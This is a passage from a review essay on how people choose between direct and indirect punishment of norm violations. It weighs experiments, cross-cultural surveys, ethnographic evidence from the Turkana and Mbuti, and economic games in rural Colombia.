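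If people punish to give offenders what they deserve, they should punish severe offences more, and if they punish to discourage everyone from offending, they should punish more when others will notice. The researchers expected severity to increase only direct punishment, which is easier to adjust to the offence. They expected an audience to increase only indirect punishment, because gossip can spread the message that such behaviour is unacceptable.

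| Rating on a scale from 1 to 7 | Slight damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| How much the offender deserves punishment | 4.35 | 5.28 |
| Willingness to punish directly | 2.04 | 2.65 |
| Willingness to punish indirectly | 3.41 | 4.04 |

Severity increased both kinds of punishment by about the same amount, and audience size affected neither. This seems to mean that people punish for retribution, but participants' own explanations suggested the opposite, since their willingness to punish rose with their support for deterrence and not with their support for retribution. The researchers conclude that people misjudge their own motives.

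But the manipulation meant to test deterrence did not work. Participants who read that many guests could observe the punishment rated it no more observable than the others did (3.29 versus 3.49 out of 7). If they did not notice the difference, it could not have affected their answers. The researchers acknowledge this and advise caution. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that severity matters, but very little evidence that deterrence does not.

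Even a successful version would have tested only one kind of deterrence, because audience size matters to someone who wants to warn other people but not to someone who only wants this offender to stop. Stronger reactions to severe offences could reflect deterrence as well as retribution, since people have more reason to prevent severe offences than slight ones. The diary study linked confrontation to a wish to change someone who matters to the punisher. The vignettes didn't test this motive, partly because they all described offences against somebody else.

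The severity result also shows a difference between imagining a punishment and carrying it out. British participants became more willing to confront the offender as the damage increased, just as the Dutch diarists felt stronger urges to confront people who had done something worse. But the diarists confronted those people less often. Vignettes probably measure how much people would like to punish, which makes them useful for studying motives but unreliable for predicting confrontations.

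Vignette studies also differ in which kind of punishment participants prefer. The British participants were far more willing to punish indirectly than directly (3.71 versus 2.33). In the Dutch jacket study, which used similar statements and the same seven-point scale, participants leaned towards direct aggression, even when the jacket belonged to someone else (3.49 versus 3.22). This difference may be partly due to age, since the Dutch participants were 21 on average and the British participants 47, and partly due to the details of the stories.

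### Learning how to respond from others

None of these studies shows where people get their ideas about the right response. If people follow metanorms, they should respond differently after learning how others respond. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), by Désilets, Hétu and three colleagues, tested this online with 314 people in Quebec. Participants read 17 scenarios, such as a parent swearing in a daycare, and chose one of four responses to each.

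At this stage, they chose to do nothing 73 percent of the time, to gossip 12 percent, to make a derogatory remark to the person 10 percent, and to avoid the person in future 5 percent. When they did punish, they chose an indirect response about 63 percent of the time, but the main finding is that they usually wouldn't punish at all. The contrast with the diaries is understandable, because the Dutch participants reported the violations they found most important, and most of those had affected them personally.

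The options also made confrontation unattractive. A derogatory remark is a harsh way to confront someone, and participants could not choose to ask the person politely to stop. Some of those who chose to do nothing might have chosen a polite request if it had been available. Désilets and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate of inaction may hide responses the study did not offer.

Participants then read 22 new scenarios. For each, they guessed how an earlier participant had responded before seeing that person's real answer. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 were gossip for one group, exclusion for another and confrontation for a third. Only three of the 22 answers were to do nothing. Finally, participants answered the original 17 scenarios again. The table shows how much the estimated probability of each response changed, in percentage points.

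| Response | Saw mostly gossip | Saw mostly exclusion | Saw mostly confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | +3.42 | +1.01 | +0.96 |
| Exclusion | +0.13 | +1.43 | +0.27 |
| Confrontation | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.64 |

Each punishment increased most in the group that had seen it most often, but only for gossip was the increase significantly larger than in both other groups. The exclusion group's increase in exclusion was not significantly larger than the confrontation group's, and the confrontation group's increase in confrontation was not significantly larger than the gossip group's. The exclusion group had also chosen exclusion more often from the start.

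The changes are small in absolute terms. The estimated probability of gossip more than doubled, from 2.55 to 5.97 percent, and that of confrontation rose from 1.00 to 1.64 percent. These estimates are lower than the raw percentages, probably because they describe a typical participant's response to a scenario of average inappropriateness, and a few participants and scenarios account for much of the punishment. Even after seeing strangers punish in 19 of 22 cases, a typical participant would still usually do nothing. The experiment may underestimate how much people learn from those around them, because participants saw a few minutes of answers from anonymous people rather than spending years among colleagues or neighbours.

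Participants had watched others respond to different violations, so they weren't simply copying what they had seen. They changed how they would respond without rating the 17 violations as more inappropriate overall the second time, which fits the idea that rules about punishment are partly separate from the norms they protect. However, when they switched from doing nothing to punishing, they rated the violation slightly more severely, by 0.23 points out of 7.

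It is less clear that participants learned a metanorm. They saw what others would do, but not whether anyone approved of it. People may copy a common response because they think it is expected of them, because they assume others know what works, or because they have guessed what the researchers want. An experiment could separate the first two reasons by showing some participants what most people do and others what most people consider right.

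The sample also limits the conclusions. Of the 314 participants, 293 were women, nearly all were white, and they had 18 years of education on average. Men confronted violators more often than women did in Athens, so a more balanced sample might have chosen confrontation more often. All the answers were also hypothetical, so nobody had to face the person they said they would insult or avoid.

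## How the choice of sanction varies across societies

Most of the experiments described so far took place in Europe and North America, where police and courts deal with serious offences. People elsewhere may respond to violations differently because they have other metanorms or depend more on their neighbours. Researchers have compared societies by asking people which responses they consider appropriate, searching anthropologists' accounts of small communities and running games in villages.

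### What people in 57 countries consider appropriate

For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Kimmo Eriksson and an international team surveyed 22,863 people, about four in five of them students. Participants watched an animation of someone depleting a shared resource and read about people who listened to music on headphones at a funeral, slept in a restaurant, sang in a library or read a newspaper at the cinema. For each case, they rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark to the person, talk to somebody else about them, avoid them in future or do nothing. In two other scenarios, someone responded to a violation with physical force.

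The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate), and their correlations with three traits of the countries. Power distance is the degree to which people accept that power is distributed unequally.

| Response | Average rating | Median income | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.67 | +0.45 | +0.48 | −0.51 |
| Make an angry remark | 2.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 | +0.34 |
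| Gossip | 2.40 | +0.58 | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Avoid the person | 2.02 | −0.37 | −0.37 | +0.36 |
| Use physical force | 1.80 | −0.67 | −0.61 | +0.69 |

The average for physical force isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from different scenarios. Participants rated an angry remark highest in 26 countries and doing nothing highest in the other 31. In 13 of those 31, they still preferred an angry remark to gossip or avoidance, so they approved of confrontation more than of either indirect sanction in 39 of the 57 countries. Of the three sanctions, gossip was preferred in 17 countries and avoidance only in Thailand.

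Angry remarks tended to get higher ratings in poorer, less individualistic countries where people accept unequal power. These links are modest, and the traits often occur together, so the survey can't show which of them matters.

Gossip and avoidance are both indirect, but countries that approved more of gossip tended to approve less of avoidance (a correlation of −0.57) and of physical force (−0.72). Countries that approved more of avoidance also tended to approve more of physical force (+0.56). The researchers' method of standardizing the ratings somewhat exaggerates the negative correlations, but they don't think this accounts for the pattern. It is therefore misleading to divide countries into those that prefer direct punishment and those that prefer indirect. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may see avoidance as a punishment because it changes how they treat the violator,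 whereas gossip changes only what they tell someone else. Gossip may also seem less appropriate in collectivist societies because the listener is more likely to be close to the violator.

The sanctions people approve of can differ from those that work best. The review *Punishment* describes an analysis of experiments in 18 societies, which found that the threat of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy societies with high trust. Yet people in wealthier countries approve less of angry remarks and physical force as sanctions. The comparison is rough because laboratory fines are usually anonymous. The analysis also found signs that researchers publish favourable results more often.

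Approving of a sanction is also different from using it. Participants reported how often they confronted people, avoided them or gossiped about them. Across countries, approval of a sanction correlated with its reported use at 0.40 for angry remarks, 0.49 for avoidance and 0.60 for gossip, so approval accounts for only 16 to 36 percent of the variation between countries in reported use. These reports may be inaccurate, since far more passengers in Athens said they would confront a litterer than actually did.

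### Whether people in small societies pay to punish

Many researchers who study costly punishment believe it helped people cooperate before there were states. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, argues that they have read too much into laboratory results. He accepts what he calls the narrow reading, that experiments with fines measure how strongly people object to free riding. The wide reading is that these experiments reproduce how people sustain cooperation outside the laboratory, and he finds no good evidence for it in descriptions of small societies without central authority.

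He relies partly on the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's 2005 study of the Ju/'hoansi, a people in Botswana. Most of the punishment in its 171 episodes was verbal. Physical confrontation occurred in 2 percent of episodes, or about three, and never caused serious injury. Punishers suffered some negative consequence in 8 percent, or about 14, but this figure includes broken friendships and the loss of a group member who was driven out. None of these cases concerned sharing or economic free riding.

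The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in East Africa, avoid confrontation in another way. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked them what they did about lazy or stingy people, they most often said they moved away from such people.

Guala also retells a story from Colin Turnbull's work among the Mbuti of central Africa, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others ridiculed him, and one of the leading men suggested that he leave if he was too important to hunt as their equal. Cephu's own group was too small to hunt alone, so he apologized, and the others took all his meat. Later that night, someone brought his family food.

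Cephu lost a good deal, but no one person bore the burden of punishing him. Guala distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing, which is what the punisher gives up, from the relative cost, which is how much worse off the punisher ends up than people who leave the punishing to others. When a whole camp acts together, both costs are small, and the offender can't easily retaliate. From about 1200 to 1800, many villages in the Italian Alps instead rewarded people for enforcing the rules. Their charters appointed guards to protect the common pastures, and the guards kept a third of each fine.

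These examples are better evidence that people choose punishments involving little risk or effort for themselves than that they prefer indirect ones. The Mbuti insulted Cephu to his face and took his food, which is direct punishment. Guala's example of the Chaldean community in Detroit fits a preference for indirect punishment better. Its members reproached each other directly only over minor matters, such as recycling, and dealt with serious ones through gossip.

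Wiessner's own conclusion was more favourable to costly punishment than Guala's. If one episode in 12 or 13 ends badly for the punisher, people may still hesitate to criticize others. The rate of harm could also be low because people speak up only when they expect no trouble, in which case it understates the risk of confronting everyone who deserves it.

### Collective punishment among the Turkana

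Some of the strongest evidence against Guala's view comes from the Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya. They have no central government, yet several hundred warriors at a time join raids to take cattle from neighbouring peoples. A warrior has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a raid, which gives him a reason to stay at the back or desert. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids and found that communities punished cowards and deserters, sometimes with collective beatings and fines. Most warriors on a raid were not related and did not meet every day, so close personal ties can't easily explain their cooperation.

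According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew collected the data over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. The researchers worked with herders in a town because the surrounding settlements were at risk of raids. The evidence therefore presumably depends on what the men reported, and it is hard to know how many warriors would desert if nobody punished them.

These beatings and fines are severe direct punishments for free riding, a kind of punishment Guala thought small societies rarely used. But men of about the same age carry them out as a group, much as the Mbuti acted together against Cephu. The Turkana therefore show that direct punishment can support cooperation without a state, but not that individuals will punish alone when doing so leaves them worse off.

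In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) examined why people take part in punishing others. Turkana adults heard about an imaginary warrior who saw someone act like a coward. They were much more likely to disapprove of the warrior if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. Participants were also more likely to consider a punishment wrong if the warrior acted alone without consulting others, or if he didn't belong to the group responsible for punishing.

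These metanorms could solve the problem of second-order free riding by giving people a reason not to leave punishment to others. But Mathew heard of no real case in which the Turkana had directly punished someone for failing to punish. Such failures may be rare or hard to detect, or milder consequences may be enough. Some participants said they would refuse to help someone who had failed to punish, so the Turkana may use an indirect sanction to make people take part in a direct one.

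### Sanctions recorded in 131 societies

A few well-known peoples may not be typical. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, searched one ethnography, or anthropological description, for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies. They looked for punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaking rules about religion or food. They counted a society as having a type of punishment if the text described people using it or expecting it for any of these offences.

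| Punishment | Societies with evidence | Where evidence was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 38% | Societies that rely more on hunting |
| Material, such as fines | 35% | Societies that store food |
| Execution | 34% | Societies with social classes |
| Reputational | 25% | Egalitarian societies and those that don't store food |

The links for physical punishment and execution are weaker than the others. The published estimates imply that the odds of finding material punishment were almost five times as high in societies that store food. The odds of finding reputational punishment were almost five times as high in egalitarian societies, and about three times as high in those that don't store food.

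One plausible reason is that people can fine someone only if that person has something to take. Where nobody stores food, people also depend on what others share each day, so a bad reputation can do serious harm. This fits Panchanathan and Boyd's model, in which the threat of losing aid deters free riders. But Garfield and colleagues had predicted that reputational punishment would be more common in stratified societies with food storage, so this explanation came after the results.

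Garfield and colleagues present the figures as evidence against Guala, because physical and material punishments and executions are far from rare in small societies without central leaders. The figures show that people in such societies punish directly, but not that individual punishers lose anything by doing so, because the coding ignored such losses and didn't separate personal revenge from punishment by institutions. Adultery was also the most commonly recorded offence, appearing in 59 percent of the texts, compared with 25 percent for food rule violations. Guala had already made an exception for sexual conflict, which often leads to violence and can split a group.

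The percentages also don't reliably show how often people use each sanction, because a single mention of an execution counts as much as a description of daily gossip. Anthropologists may never hear much of the gossip, as Garfield and colleagues acknowledge, so 25 percent is probably an underestimate for reputational punishment. Longer texts contained more evidence of every type of punishment, although the analysis adjusted for length.

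Small societies also differ in who punishes. Garfield and colleagues describe a study of 444 offences among the Mentawai of Indonesia, which found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims usually demanded the penalty themselves, often with a mediator's help. In 333 court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, by contrast, third parties often played an important part, mainly by restoring relationships.

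### Paying to punish selfish neighbours in Colombia

The games in rural Colombia suggest that people may need direct punishment even in a village where everyone knows who is selfish. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports a study in which 496 people saw photographs of the adults in their community and marked those they considered especially generous or selfish. In one game, they received 15,000 pesos (about 3 dollars), which they could keep or spend on punishment. Each 1,000 pesos they spent took 4,000 from a person of their choice. In a separate game, they could share money with others. Nobody learned who had rewarded or punished them.

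Based on the published counts, the average participant punished about two others and gave money to about nine. In three of the four communities, participants were much more likely to punish neighbours they personally considered selfish (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82). The link described earlier between punishment and a general reputation for selfishness remained after the analysis accounted for these personal opinions. This makes it less likely that participants were acting only on private grudges, although a single mark for selfishness can't capture every grudge.

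A bad reputation predicted who was denied gifts less well than it predicted who was punished. In three communities, participants gave less often to neighbours they personally considered selfish, but the correlations were only between −0.14 and −0.42. People whom the community as a whole considered selfish were, if anything, slightly more likely to receive money. Redhead and colleagues suspect that some of these people were too poor to be generous, and that neighbours gave to them because they needed it. A refusal to help would have hurt them most, and that may have made neighbours reluctant to refuse.

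The games don't show how people choose between the two sanctions when they compete. Participants had separate money for each game, so refusing to share with someone didn't make it cheaper to punish them. In the punishment game, they could only punish or keep the money, the kind of restriction that Pedersen and colleagues criticized. The results show that reputation can guide direct punishment as well as refusals to share, but testing whether one sanction crowds out the other would require offering both in the same decision.

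People may also have punished for different reasons in different places. In the lowland community, those who punished more also gave more and took less in a third game, where players could take coins from others. Punishers in the coastal and altiplano communities took more and were not especially generous. Redhead and colleagues suggest that some of them wanted to reduce differences in wealth rather than enforce a norm. In one community, people with a reputation for generosity were somewhat more likely to be punished. This resembles the fining of contributors, which researchers have found more in some societies than in others.

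### Whether people avoid confrontation because others disapprove

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that people who confront a violator risk retaliation as well as disapproval and dislike from those around them. But in most countries in the 57-country survey, people rated confrontation as more appropriate than gossip, which suggests that disapproval is not the main reason people avoid confrontation.

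In almost every country, survey participants considered an angry remark more appropriate the worse the behaviour was, but neither the passengers in Cologne nor the Dutch diarists confronted people more often for worse violations. Fear of a dangerous offender can explain this difference better than a rule against confrontation. The comparison is imperfect, because the survey covered minor violations and the diarists may have been absent more often when a violation was serious.

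Metanorms may also explain why people so often do nothing. Participants in 31 countries rated doing nothing as the best response, so a passenger who ignores litter may not be breaking any rule about punishment. This would help explain why people rarely confront strangers, but not why some of those who stay silent then refuse to help the litterer.

The strongest evidence for metanorms comes from the Turkana, who approve of beating a coward but not of one man doing so on his own initiative. Mathew infers that they punish collectively because it makes the punishment legitimate, not just because it is less burdensome. But a community could have adopted this rule because men who punished alone started feuds. People today might then follow the rule without thinking about retaliation, even though the danger of retaliation is why it exists.

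Metanorms can also change how dangerous punishment is. Mathew's participants disapproved more of a man who retaliated when his punishment was deserved than when it was undeserved. A punisher who expects the community's support has less to fear from the offender. Where people disapprove of confrontation, the offender may find it easier to retaliate, so disapproval and fear of retaliation would both discourage the punisher.

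This evidence suggests that metanorms explain differences in punishment between societies better than they explain why people avoid confrontations they approve of. The Colombian games can't separate the effect of disapproval from that of fear of retaliation, because confidentiality protected punishers from both. A new version could reveal each punisher's identity only to the offender in some communities and only to neighbours in others. It would suggest fear of retaliation if people punished less when the offender would find out, and concern about disapproval if they punished less when only neighbours would. The neighbours would have to keep the punisher's identity from the offender, which may be difficult in a village.
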